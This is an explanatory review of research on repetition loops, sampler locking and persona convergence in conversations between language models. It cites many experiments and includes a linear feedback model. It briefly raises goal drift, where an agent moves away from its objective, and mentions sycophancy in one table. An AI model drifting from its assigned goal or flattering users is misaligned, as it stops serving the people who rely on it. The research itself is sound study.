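# Whether token-level self-reinforcement explains persona and goal convergence in language models

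## Repetition loops, personas and the question of a common cause

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When a model runs for long enough, its output often settles into one of two patterns, both of which researchers call attractors. In a repetition loop, the same sequence of tokens recurs verbatim until something stops it. In the other pattern, the wording keeps changing but the text settles into one voice, theme or set of traits. This second pattern is easiest to see when copies of a model talk to each other without a human.

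Self-reinforcement causes repetition loops. The more often a phrase appears in the text, the more likely the model is to repeat it. It is still an open question whether the same process also causes a model's voice and themes to settle. The question also matters for goal drift, in which an AI agent's behaviour moves away from its original objective, because an agent also builds on its own output for long stretches.

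### From scores to tokens

The technical name for this way of writing is autoregressive generation. The model takes in the context, which is all the text so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. That token joins the end of the context and the cycle starts again. As Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set it out, the probability of a text of $n$ tokens is a product of one-step probabilities:

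$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the preceding tokens, and the formula is the same whether a person typed them or the model generated them. (Chat systems mark whose turn is whose, but the marks are also tokens in the same context.) So a chance word choice at position 50 affects the probabilities at position 51. In self-talk, where instances of one model answer each other, this influence is only slightly less direct, because each instance reads what the other has just written.

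Before the draw, the sampler can reshape the odds. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every score first. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability becomes

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and at $T=2$ about 51%, 31% and 19%. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their order. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always picking the top token is called greedy decoding.

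Truncation sampling discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p=0.9$ and $T=1$, the example above loses its third token, and the other two rescale to about 73% and 27%. Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. All three methods target the long tail of the vocabulary, tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but that together are picked too often by an unrestricted sampler. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could have come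 next.

### Words that repeat, themes that stay

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give a clear example of a repetition loop in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text and had it continue the start of a passage about a lunar crater, using greedy decoding. After a sentence on the crater's age, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence for the rest of the sample. People almost never write like this. In the training corpus, the rate of back-to-back repetition of a whole sentence is about 0.02%. Loops also occur in newer models, including reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found loops at low temperature in every open reasoning model they tested.

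The other pattern occurs only in conversation. A forum post of February 2026, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, collects self-talk from many models, including OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. Two OLMo instances ran out of things to discuss and began saying goodbye, but neither ever left. One wrote "May the harbor of our conversation remain a place of calm and reflection", and went on to mention tides and stars. The other praised this farewell and replied with "May the quiet harbor of our dialogue remain a beacon of warmth and understanding", followed by winds and stars. The next goodbye used the harbor, tides and stars again.

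A computer can find the crater loop by counting repeated text. Pipis and colleagues label a response as looping when some run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. That test would miss the farewells because their wording changes from message to message. Their tone, structure and stock of images persist, but these are harder to count. Such patterns are usually called a persona, meaning the character that a model's text expresses, including its voice, traits and apparent beliefs. The term describes the text, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to it. Persona convergence is the movement of a long conversation towards a recurring voice, theme or set of traits, regardless of the exact words.

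In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three model instances for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic or task. They found that the vocabulary kept growing while the range of meanings stayed small and shrank somewhat. However, a conversation can stay on a narrow subject without acquiring much of a personality.

The third message in the farewell example reuses whole phrases from the first ("remain a place of calm", "Until we meet again"), which gives some support to the view that verbatim copying explains everything. The example is also only one conversation. Across its runs, the same OLMo model discussed varied topics, and the post concludes that OLMo has no clear attractor state. The goodbyes show that a theme can persist within a conversation, but "attractor" ordinarily also implies that conversations from different starting points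 end up at the same theme, which the goodbyes do not show.

### What an attractor is

A pendulum with friction comes to rest hanging straight down from almost any starting position, and it returns there after a small push. The hanging position is an attractor, and the starting positions from which the pendulum ends up there are the attractor's basin. A pendulum balanced exactly upright would also stay still, until the slightest push made it fall, so the upright position is an equilibrium but not an attractor. An attractor can also be a cycle of states that the system keeps repeating, which is the natural way to picture two instances that trade the same two messages forever.

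Mathematicians have never fully settled the definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, surveyed existing definitions, found no agreement on which was most useful and proposed his own. Under his definition, a closed set $A$ is an attractor if the starting points that end up in $A$ have positive measure (roughly, a starting point picked at random has some chance of being one of them) and no smaller closed set attracts essentially the same points. Unlike most authors, he did not require stability, which means that a system that starts near the attractor stays near it.

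One of Milnor's examples shows why the choice of definition matters. Imagine a point that moves round a circle in one direction and slows to a halt at a single spot, wherever it starts. If something nudges the resting point slightly past that spot, it has to travel the whole way round to get back. Milnor counts the spot as an attractor, but stricter definitions do not. In the stricter sense, an attractor is a set of states that trajectories approach from many starting points and return to after small disturbances. This sense is the useful one for language models because testing for approach and testing for return require different experiments.

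Most of the published evidence is about whether conversations approach a particular region, rather than whether they return to it after being disturbed. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had instances of the same model debate 20 controversial topics. They turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and compared where the conversations finished. Each model's endpoints formed their own region, separate from the nearest other model's. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins" and say that the term is an analogy. This caution is sensible, because endpoints show only that conversations arrive in particular regions. Testing whether they return would require disturbing a settled conversation and observing what happens next. The context also only grows, so it can never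 revisit an earlier state, and a return has to be defined using some summary of the text, such as its embedding.

### What "explains" could mean

The sentence "self-reinforcement explains persona convergence" can carry at least three different claims, and they need very different evidence.

The most demanding claim is that the same circuit causes both repetition loops and persona convergence. The usual candidate is the induction head, a component of the model's attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. If "Crater" followed "South" earlier, the head makes "Crater" more likely when "South" appears again. To show that such heads also drive persona convergence, researchers would have to disable them during a long conversation and find that the convergence weakened, and that disabling an equal number of other heads had no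 such effect. In Llama 3-8B-Instruct, Kong and colleagues found that some attention heads grew more active over the rounds, and that heads with induction-like behaviour were over-represented among them. This correlation is suggestive, but it does not show that the heads cause convergence, because recurring text would make copying heads more active whatever caused it to recur.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also gives direct reason to doubt that the same attention heads cause both loops and convergence. It distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts. With 32 of the token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B stopped reproducing sentences exactly and began to paraphrase them. Disabling the concept-copying heads impaired translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms but left surface copying intact. These were short tasks, not conversations, so they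 do not show which heads are at work when two models keep saying goodbye to each other. Still, if a model can lose verbatim copying and keep copying meaning, loops could disappear while convergence continues.

A weaker claim is that the same kind of feedback operates on larger units, possibly through a different mechanism. A wistful message would make the next wistful message more likely, as a repeated sentence makes its own repetition more likely. A dose-response curve could test this. Xu and colleagues measured one for sentences by pasting a sentence into the context $n$ times and measuring the probability of the next copy. The counterpart for personas would put $n$ messages with the same trait but no shared phrasing into the context, and measure how strongly the next message shows the trait. A rising curve would support the claim, while a flat one would mean that the trait was there from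 the start.

The flat curve is a real possibility, and a small experiment by Pipis and colleagues shows how easily persistence can be mistaken for feedback. They trained a small model on walks through a maze-like graph in which the walker keeps returning to a junction with five branches. With greedy decoding, the trained model kept taking the same branches, which looks like a choice reinforcing itself. But the model's second choice at the junction, which greedy decoding passes over, also stayed the same in about 60% of consecutive visits, against about 80% for the top choice. That preference came from what the model had learned, since no act of choosing the runner-up had reinforced it. Any study of personas faces the same confound, because a conversation may stay wistful when the model favors that tone at every step, without the tone reinforcing itself.

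The weakest claim is that repetition loops and converged conversations can both be described as attractors. To establish it, researchers need only show that models reach each state from many starting points and return to it after a disturbance. This would let people predict which interventions last, but it would not show that the two have a common cause. A marble in a bowl and a room with a thermostat both return to their earlier state after a disturbance, through different mechanisms. Much of the confusion in this area probably comes from treating evidence for a shared description as evidence for a shared circuit.

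### Feedback, inference and training

There are three competing explanations of persona convergence. According to the feedback explanation, text with a certain theme or tone raises the probability of more text like it, simply by accumulating in the context. This explanation would be doubtful if researchers kept replacing the model's earlier messages with neutral ones and the conversation still reached the usual theme about as quickly.

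Under the inference explanation, the model treats the context as evidence about what sort of character is writing, and continues as that character. The persona shift should then depend more on how much the text reveals about the character than on how often it is repeated. Finding that twenty copies of one bland sentence shifted the persona as far as twenty different, revealing sentences would count against this explanation.

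The training explanation is that the model has a training prior, a tendency towards certain outputs that exists before the context adds anything, and that a long conversation only reveals it. One test is whether the endpoints of conversations depend on the opening rather than the model. The scattered OLMo runs are weak evidence that they do, although the same post found that several commercial models each returned to their own theme from every opening.

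These can all be partly true. In his essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander combines training and feedback: a bias too slight to notice in any single output grows out of control when a model builds on its own earlier output. Suppose each message expresses some theme 10% more strongly than the message before it. After thirty messages, the theme is about 17 times as strong as at the start. This growth requires both factors, because feedback needs a bias to amplify, and the bias alone would leave every message just 10% above neutral.

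Inference and feedback are harder to distinguish, because inference also produces a feedback loop. Once a model has written a message as a gentle, poetic character, that message is further evidence that such a character is speaking, and the next message can be gentler and more poetic still. Both explanations therefore predict that the model's own output reinforces convergence, so an experiment that only removes that output cannot tell them apart. A better experiment would hold the amount of earlier text fixed and vary how much it reveals about its writer.

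## How a repetition loop strengthens itself and when it ends

Repetition loops are the clearest case of feedback from generated text, and two questions about them matter for the comparison with personas. The first is whether self-reinforcement is content-agnostic, meaning that it strengthens all text equally, whatever the topic. A content-agnostic process could keep a persona going but could not explain why a model settles on one persona rather than another. The second is whether changing the sampler is enough to remove a loop. If it is, researchers could remove the loops and see what remains.

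### From one copy to the next

Suppose the context contains the sentence "I love oranges" and, later, the words "I love". An induction head can promote "oranges" with the help of an attention head in an earlier layer. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's internal representation, so the representation of "oranges" records that "love" came before it. At the second "love", the induction head attends to positions with this information, including the one that holds "oranges", and raises the score of "oranges". If the sampler then draws "oranges", the context contains two copies of the sentence. The next time "love" appears, the head has two matching positions, and both hold "oranges".

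Xu and colleagues measured the effect on 3,000 sentences, a third from Wikipedia, a third from books and a third made of random tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times and tracked the probability of every token in every copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more likely in the second copy than in the first. As copies accumulated, the average token probability and the share of tokens that were the model's top choice both rose and then levelled off. Greedy decoding always picks the top choice, so it cannot stop repeating a sentence once every token in it is the top choice.

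These curves show that the probability rises, but not which component of the model raises it. Chen and Wang (2026) mention in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that researchers usually credit induction heads. The head-disabling experiment in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* supports this view, but its short tasks do not prove that the same heads still drive a loop at its hundredth cycle. It is also unclear what these heads do in long conversations between models.

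### Does it matter what the text says?

In the model that Xu and colleagues trained, ordinary sentences gained probability faster than random strings as they were repeated, and reached a higher ceiling. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to loops, because it always picks the most likely next token, and likely text reinforces itself most strongly.

This dependence is weaker in larger models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on two families of models with up to 65 billion parameters. In one example, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating random strings also raised their probability from near zero to almost 1. The results probably differ from the earlier one because these models were much bigger and had trained on trillions of tokens instead of about a hundred million.

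Yan and colleagues also looked for the smallest repetition that has an effect. They took random sentences, kept a few tokens fixed and replaced the rest with new random tokens in every copy. A single shared token was enough to trigger the effect. When two shared tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions, compared with about 0.2 when other tokens separated them. The distance between separated tokens made little difference. So a context with "Apple logo is red" and "Apple juice is red" strengthens the link from "Apple" to "red" even though the word after "Apple" changes.

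This matters for personas because it shows that reinforcement does not require sentences to repeat verbatim. A conversation that keeps mentioning harbors and stars could strengthen the link between those words even if the text around them varies. Because each link joins two particular tokens, such links could explain a recurring stock of images, but not a wistful tone that carries over into messages with no vocabulary in common.

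Models probably learn this tendency from ordinary text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. An article about a crater keeps using the word "crater", and a model has to learn this pattern to predict the article well. The tendency also helps a model follow the format of worked examples in a prompt, but it can mislead the model too. After several examples that all ended in "True", LLaMA-65B answered "True" when asked whether a sentence about falling revenue in Finland was positive.

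Training can also weaken a model's tendency to repeat itself. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificial passages that repeated one sentence, with a training objective that pushed the probability of each new copy below that of the last. The model then repeated itself much less and predicted normal text as well as before.

Self-reinforcement can therefore fairly be called "content-agnostic" in the sense that even random strings reinforce themselves. But how strongly a text reinforces itself depends on its content, at least in smaller models. A likely sentence starts closer to the point at which it takes over, and which sentences are likely depends on training.

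### Identical loops with different causes

Two loops with identical text can depend on partly different components of the model. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written texts and let it continue with greedy decoding. The output fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each prompt that led to a loop, they then built a second prompt containing only two copies of the looping text. Both prompts produced the same output, so any difference inside the model had to come from how it entered the loop.

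After the human-written prompts, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the start, but after the pasted prompts the probability began low and rose steeply around the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon also converted each attention head's output into token scores and compared the score of the token that would continue the loop with that of the most likely token that would break it. Two heads favored the loop in both conditions, but after human-written text they reached full strength only at the second cycle, when the context already contained copies for them to match. A third head strongly favored the loop only after human-written text, and a fourth only after pasted text. Almost every head slightly favored the loop after human-written text, whereas after pasted text most were close to neutral and some increasingly favored breaking the loop as it continued.

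Top-p sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. When the prompt already held several cycles, loops from pasted text mostly continued word for word, while loops from human-written text were often replaced by different ones. In one example with only light sampling, the model switched from repeating a download notice for a Mortal Kombat series to repeating one for a Justice League film.

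One interpretation is that a loop can begin for reasons that have little to do with copying, and that the copying heads take over once there is something to copy. The evidence is correlational, because Mahaut and Franzon measured what the heads contributed and did not disable any of them. The contrast was also weaker in the smallest Pythia model, which relied on the same two heads in both conditions. Even so, the result makes it harder to infer a shared circuit from similar behavior. If two identical loops can have partly different causes, a loop and a persona that merely resemble each other could easily have different causes too.

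### The odds of escape

A loop ends when the sampler draws a token that breaks the pattern. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, works out how often this happens. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the score of the loop's next token and the score of its best rival. The formula for temperature gives the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{p_{\text{rival}}}{p_{\text{loop}}}=e^{-\Delta/T}$$

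Every other token in the vocabulary is also a possible exit. If $S_i$ is the sum of these ratios over all the rivals at step $i$ of the loop, the sampler stays in the loop at that step with probability $1/(1+S_i)$. For a loop of $k$ tokens, the probability of leaving at some point during one full cycle is

$$r(T)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1+S_i(T)}$$

At low temperature, one term in this expression outweighs all the others, namely the one with the smallest gap anywhere in the cycle. If $\Delta$ now stands for that smallest gap, and only one rival has it, the escape probability per cycle is approximately

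$$r(T)\approx e^{-\Delta/T}$$

This law has the same form as the Arrhenius law, which chemists use for the rate at which molecules get over an energy barrier, so Farid calls the gap a barrier. The law for loops follows almost directly from how samplers compute probabilities, so it would be surprising if it failed. Farid estimated the barriers of 22 GPT-2 loops from their escape probabilities at different temperatures, and the estimates differed from the measured gaps by a median of 6.9%.

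The barrier grows as the loop repeats. Farid had the smallest version of GPT-2 continue 40 prompts with greedy decoding, and 37 of the outputs ended in a loop. The median barrier was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. A barrier of 0.36 is small, since at temperature 1 the best rival is still about 70% as likely as the loop's own token. The table shows what the later barriers imply.

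| Cycle | Median barrier | Temperature | Escape per cycle, $e^{-\Delta/T}$ | Escape per cycle, three exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.5 | 0.95% | 2.8% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 1 | 9.7% | 24% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 1 | 2.7% | 7.6% |

Halving the temperature squares the escape probability, so a moderate change in temperature has a large effect. Under the simple law, a loop in its twentieth cycle at temperature 0.5 would last about 1,400 more cycles on average if the barrier did not change. The median GPT-2 loop is 23 tokens long, so 1,400 cycles would be over 30,000 tokens.

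The simple law is exact only in the limit of low temperature. At temperature 1 it is a rough guide and usually underestimates the chance of escape, because the loop can also exit through rivals with slightly larger gaps. Farid accounts for these with a simplified model in which each cycle of a GPT-2 loop has three equally good exits. This gives $r=1-(1+e^{-\Delta/T})^{-3}$, which produces the last column of the table. The number three comes from fitting the model to the data, so those figures are also approximate.

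Farid also had the models generate text freely, with 120 samples of 200 tokens at each temperature. At temperature 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's samples ended in a loop. The share fell to 27% at 0.5, to at most 6% at 0.7, and to zero from 0.9 upwards. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, looped somewhat more often at low temperatures (74% at 0.3 and 48% at 0.5) and also had no loops by 0.9.

Whether a loop can last forever depends on whether its barrier keeps growing. If the barrier rose by a fixed amount with every cycle, the chances of escape would shrink so quickly that their sum over infinitely many cycles would be finite, and at any temperature some loops would never end. If the barrier levels off, every further cycle has at least some minimum chance of escape, so the loop must eventually end. Farid compared several growth curves, and one that levels off fitted best for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and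 26 of 37 Pythia-160M loops, with median ceilings of 4.2 and 3.6. A loop that must end can still last a long time, so the safe temperature depends on the length of the output. In GPT-2, a typical loop has an even chance of surviving one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and 1,024 cycles at 0.40.

Whether the barrier levels off in newer models is less clear. Chen and Wang followed repeated sentences through 200 copies in eleven instruction-tuned models. The preference for the next copy rose steeply at first, then mostly kept rising slowly. This may be compatible with Farid's result, because Chen and Wang's curves follow the typical token in a sentence, whereas Farid's barrier is the weakest point in the loop. After 200 copies, the median chance of escaping the loop per repetition without truncation ranged from about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B to less than 0.02% in Qwen3-8B.

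Barriers also rise with model size. Across four Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, Farid found median ceilings of 3.0, 3.6, 4.5 and 4.8. Yet a common observation is that bigger models loop less. In experiments by Pipis and colleagues on competition mathematics, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its low-temperature responses, against 37% for a model from the same family with 32 billion. These findings are compatible if larger models enter loops less often but leave them less easily, which would also fit the stronger reinforcement that Yan and colleagues saw in larger models. However, Farid's largest model is smaller than the smallest one in the mathematics experiments, so nobody has yet shown both effects in the same models.

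### When the sampler closes the exit

According to the escape law, a model can always leave a loop if the temperature is above zero. Chen and Wang prove this for pure sampling, which draws from the whole vocabulary. They call a position in a loop locked if the sampler continues the loop there with probability one. Pure sampling has no locked positions because it gives every token a nonzero probability.

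Truncation can take that chance away. Under top-p with a threshold of 0.9, a loop token with a probability of 91% fills the quota alone, so the sampler discards everything else and rescales 91% to 100%. In general, if $q$ is the model's probability for the loop's next token and $\pi$ is a top-p threshold above one half, the position locks exactly when

$$q\ge\pi$$

Min-p locks a position when the best rival's probability is below the set fraction of $q$. With a fraction of 0.1, for example, a loop token at 80% locks if no rival reaches 8%. A loop becomes inescapable when all its positions lock and stay locked. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p to prevent degenerate text, but inside a loop it discards the unlikely tokens that are the only way out.

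Raising the temperature does not necessarily end a loop. Some programs, including llama.cpp, truncate first and apply the temperature afterwards. If only one token survives truncation, its probability is 100% at any temperature. Other programs apply the temperature first, so a low temperature makes locking easier. At temperature 0.7, a loop token needs a probability of only about 82% to guarantee a lock under top-p 0.9.

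To see how often real models meet these conditions, Chen and Wang tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. They collected English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, along with handwritten lines of dialogue, list items and code, and pasted each text into the context up to 200 times. From the model's scores at every position, they calculated exactly what any sampler would do, without generating text. Under top-p 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, while none were under pure sampling.

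Those percentages describe loops that the experimenters built by hand, so they don't measure how often models enter loops on their own. Chen and Wang also had models write lists, tables and other structured text, where loops are common. With the samplers that their developers recommend, Qwen3-4B looped until it hit the length limit in 59 of 360 outputs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 54. At temperature 0.6 without truncation, the counts were still 53 and 40, although no position can lock under those settings. Within a limit of 3,000 tokens, a very small chance of escape has almost the same effect as no chance. At temperature 1 without truncation, the counts fell to 24 and 0.

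Breaking a loop also does not guarantee good text. Farid tried raising GPT-2's temperature whenever it entered a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of outputs with exact loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the outputs still repeated short phrases more than nearly all human text does. He also tried returning to the start of the loop and sampling again. At temperature 0.5, this removed every exact loop, but 91% of the outputs were still repetitive. Farid attributes the problem to the repeated text in the context, which changes to the sampler don't remove. That explanation fits the first experiment better than the second, because returning to the start of the loop deletes the repeated text. The remaining repetition in the second experiment probably has more to do with the temperature, since most of what GPT-2 writes at 0.5 is repetitive anyway.

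Penalties on repeated tokens work better, as long as they keep growing. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared. Chen and Wang show that a presence penalty of 1 only raises the probability that guarantees a lock from 90% to about 96%, and in ten of the eleven models at least 77% of the texts stayed locked. A frequency penalty that counts every occurrence in the context grows with each copy, and none of the texts stayed locked under it. But it also penalizes words that a text has to repeat. On the structured tasks, even a mild version reduced the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced from 66% to 43%.

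A popular alternative called DRY penalizes only tokens that would extend a verbatim match, and the penalty grows with the length of the match. To avoid damaging formatting, DRY restarts its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so the penalty stays small in loops made of short lines or table entries. Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five models, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 under DRY alone to zero.

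So a suitable sampler can remove verbatim loops almost completely. Researchers studying personas could apply the same penalty while copies of a model talk to each other. If the conversation still settled into its usual voice, long verbatim repeats could not be what sustains that voice.

### Loops that begin with a learning error

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but something else has to start it. Pipis and colleagues argue that in reasoning models, errors in learning often start loops. They studied a student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, that learned from text written by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its responses to competition problems, while the teacher looped in 4%. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would have looped just as rarely. The student also looped more on hard problems (51%)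 than on easy ones (13%).

Another version of the maze task by Pipis and colleagues shows how such an error can produce a loop. In the training walks, the next step from the five-way junction is toward the goal 70% of the time and back to the start 30% of the time. The model has trouble learning which branch is correct, so it splits the 70% across all five, about 14% each. Returning to the start is easy to learn and keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding therefore tends to choose the return, and the model goes back and forth between the start and the junction.

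A higher temperature lets the model leave the junction but doesn't teach it which branch is right. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 tokens, while a perfect learner would have needed about 25. Among real reasoning models, the OpenThinker students similarly hardly loop at high temperatures but still write much longer solutions than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call a higher temperature a stopgap.

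Pipis and colleagues describe self-reinforcement as a catalyst for loops that begin in other ways, and the maze task supports this. With the training data described so far, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant however long the model had been looping. They then replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only went back and forth, and the probability climbed towards 100% as a loop went on. (These results come from a corrected version of the paper, for which they retrained the small models after a reader noticed a technical fault.) So a model can loop without self-reinforcement, and a very small amount of repetitive training data is enough to add it.

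Reasoning models can also get stuck without repeating themselves exactly. In one trace that Pipis and colleagues examined, the model derived the same fact several times in different words before it began repeating itself verbatim. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 grade-school mathematics problems at temperature 0.2. None of its attempts contained an exact loop, but in 13 the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it ran out of tokens. The escape law does not cover this kind of repetition because it applies only to a fixed sequence of tokens.

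## The case that the same feedback produces persona convergence

A model can get stuck rewriting the same step in new words without entering a repetition loop. Feedback could explain this if it also works on units larger than tokens. The context carries a mood, a subject and attitudes as well as particular words, so a slight leaning in mood, subject or attitude could build up over a conversation without any sentence being repeated.

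This view needs no mechanism beyond ordinary text generation. It explains why convergence takes many turns, and why a model that ends up behaving oddly can seem ordinary in a single answer. It also explains why the pattern is so clear in self-talk, since two copies of a model have only their shared history to draw on, while a human partner keeps bringing in new material.

### Copies of copies

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander applies this idea to conversations between two copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, which often spiral into rapturous discussion of spiritual bliss, Buddhism and the nature of consciousness. Anthropic says it did not intend this.

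Alexander compares the spiral to an experiment with pictures. If a user asks ChatGPT to reproduce an image exactly, the copy comes out slightly wrong, and the user can then ask for a copy of the copy. In the examples he shows, after many rounds the people in the picture had become grotesque caricatures of Black people. He attributes this to a slight bias towards adding diversity, which builds up from copy to copy. In the same way, a question to Claude about flatworm genetics gets an answer about flatworm genetics, but a faint spiritual leaning can accumulate over hundreds of exchanges with no other subject. (The comparison is imperfect. Each new picture depends only on the one before, while Claude can still read the whole conversation, including its neutral opening.)

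A simple linear model makes the argument precise. Let $x_t$ be how strongly message $t$ shows some trait, with 0 as neutral. Suppose that each message keeps a fraction $a$ of the previous message's leaning and adds a constant bias $b$:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b$$

So $a$ is the strength of the feedback, and $b$ is the leaning that the model would show straight after a neutral message. The conversation settles when the next message is the same as the last, that is, when $x=ax+b$. For $a$ between 0 and 1, this gives

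$$x^*=\frac{b}{1-a}$$

A conversation that starts at neutral ($x_0=0$) approaches this value along the curve

$$x_t=\frac{b}{1-a}\left(1-a^t\right)$$

The table shows the results for a bias of $b=0.1$.

| Message | No feedback, $a=0$ | $a=0.5$ | $a=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5th | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 30th | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

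All three conversations begin with the same message, so testing single answers could not distinguish them. Strong feedback multiplies the bias by ten, while moderate feedback only doubles it. But the bias determines the direction, so with $b=-0.1$ the strong-feedback conversation ends at $-1.0$, which is equally extreme in the opposite direction. With $b=0$, it ends at neutral for any feedback strength $a$ below 1.

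The earlier example of a theme that grows by 10% with every message corresponds to $a=1.1$ and $b=0$. When $a$ is above 1, there is no stable resting point, and the growth continues until something outside this model stops it, such as a limit on how blissful a message can get. Feedback this strong can create a persona without a built-in bias, but the direction then depends on which way the opening leaned, so different conversations should reach opposite extremes. If Claude keeps ending up in bliss from varied openings, it probably has a built-in bias too.

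The model is crude, since one number cannot describe a persona. It also doesn't specify what produces the feedback. Either copying words or inferring a character from the previous message would make $a$ positive.

### A thousand rounds without a task

Experiments by Kong and colleagues provide the fullest evidence that conversations narrow. They told three instances of a model their names and added, "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." In each round the instances spoke in random order, and a separate model decided who received each message. Every instance could use the recent conversation and a searchable memory of older rounds. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each completed three runs of 1,000 rounds.

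To compare meaning, Kong and colleagues computed an embedding for every block of ten rounds and took the cosine distance between blocks, which is 0 when two embeddings point the same way. Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from a run's first block was only 0.19. They also had models continue six Reddit discussions and compared the continuations with what people had written. Over 20,000 tokens, the human threads averaged a distance of 0.51 from their opening passage, while the models' continuations averaged 0.37. The human threads had more participants, but adjusting for this removed only about a tenth of the gap.

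Runs had used an average of 3,572 different words by round 500. Rare words eventually turn up in any long text, so vocabulary would have grown anyway, and random draws from each run's own word frequencies would have produced 3,382 different words. But in the last 200 rounds, new words appeared about twice as often as they would have in such draws.

These distances show that the conversations stayed near their starting points, but not that they narrowed, since a conversation that never moved would also score low. Two other measures address narrowing more directly, and both show some, though the amount differs. In a topic model, which sorts text by the words that occur together, the effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. The Vendi score, which measures how varied a set of passages is, fell only from 0.716 to 0.696.

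Kong and colleagues also fitted a curve to the first 50 rounds of each run and used it to predict the final 50. The curve has the same form as the one from the linear model, but it describes distance from the first round instead of the trait. The predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.69 and were off by 0.06 on average. Feedback with $a$ below 1 would produce such a curve, but almost any process that changes quickly at first and then levels off would fit about as well.

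### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

The study then tested thirteen kinds of intervention, mostly with three 200-round runs per condition. In the table, "more alike" means separate runs of the same model ended up closer together in meaning.

| Intervention | Effect on the range of meaning |
|---|---|
| Temperature from 0 to 2 | No reliable gain; incoherent text at 2 |
| Messages of up to 1,500 tokens instead of 200 | Runs more alike in three of four models |
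| Penalty on resembling recent messages | Runs more alike |
| No long-term memory | Runs more alike |
| More varied selection from memory | Runs more alike in two of four models |
| Different prompts, including assigned personas | No reliable gain; runs often more alike |
| Three different models in one conversation | Runs slightly more alike |
| Models fine-tuned to refuse less | No gain; runs more alike for one of two |
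| Steering against sycophancy | No reliable change |
| Reinforcement learning for diversity | Runs less alike, but incoherent text |
| One, five or ten instances | No reliable gain; runs more alike in some models |
| Two other multi-agent frameworks | No reliable gain; runs more alike in some models |
| Unrelated passages every 30 rounds | Temporary displacement |

Even when the three instances in one condition received the detailed backgrounds of Herbert Simon, Judea Pearl and Deborah Mayo, their conversations were no more varied than before. Reinforcement learning did make the runs differ more from one another, but each degenerated into a different kind of nonsense.

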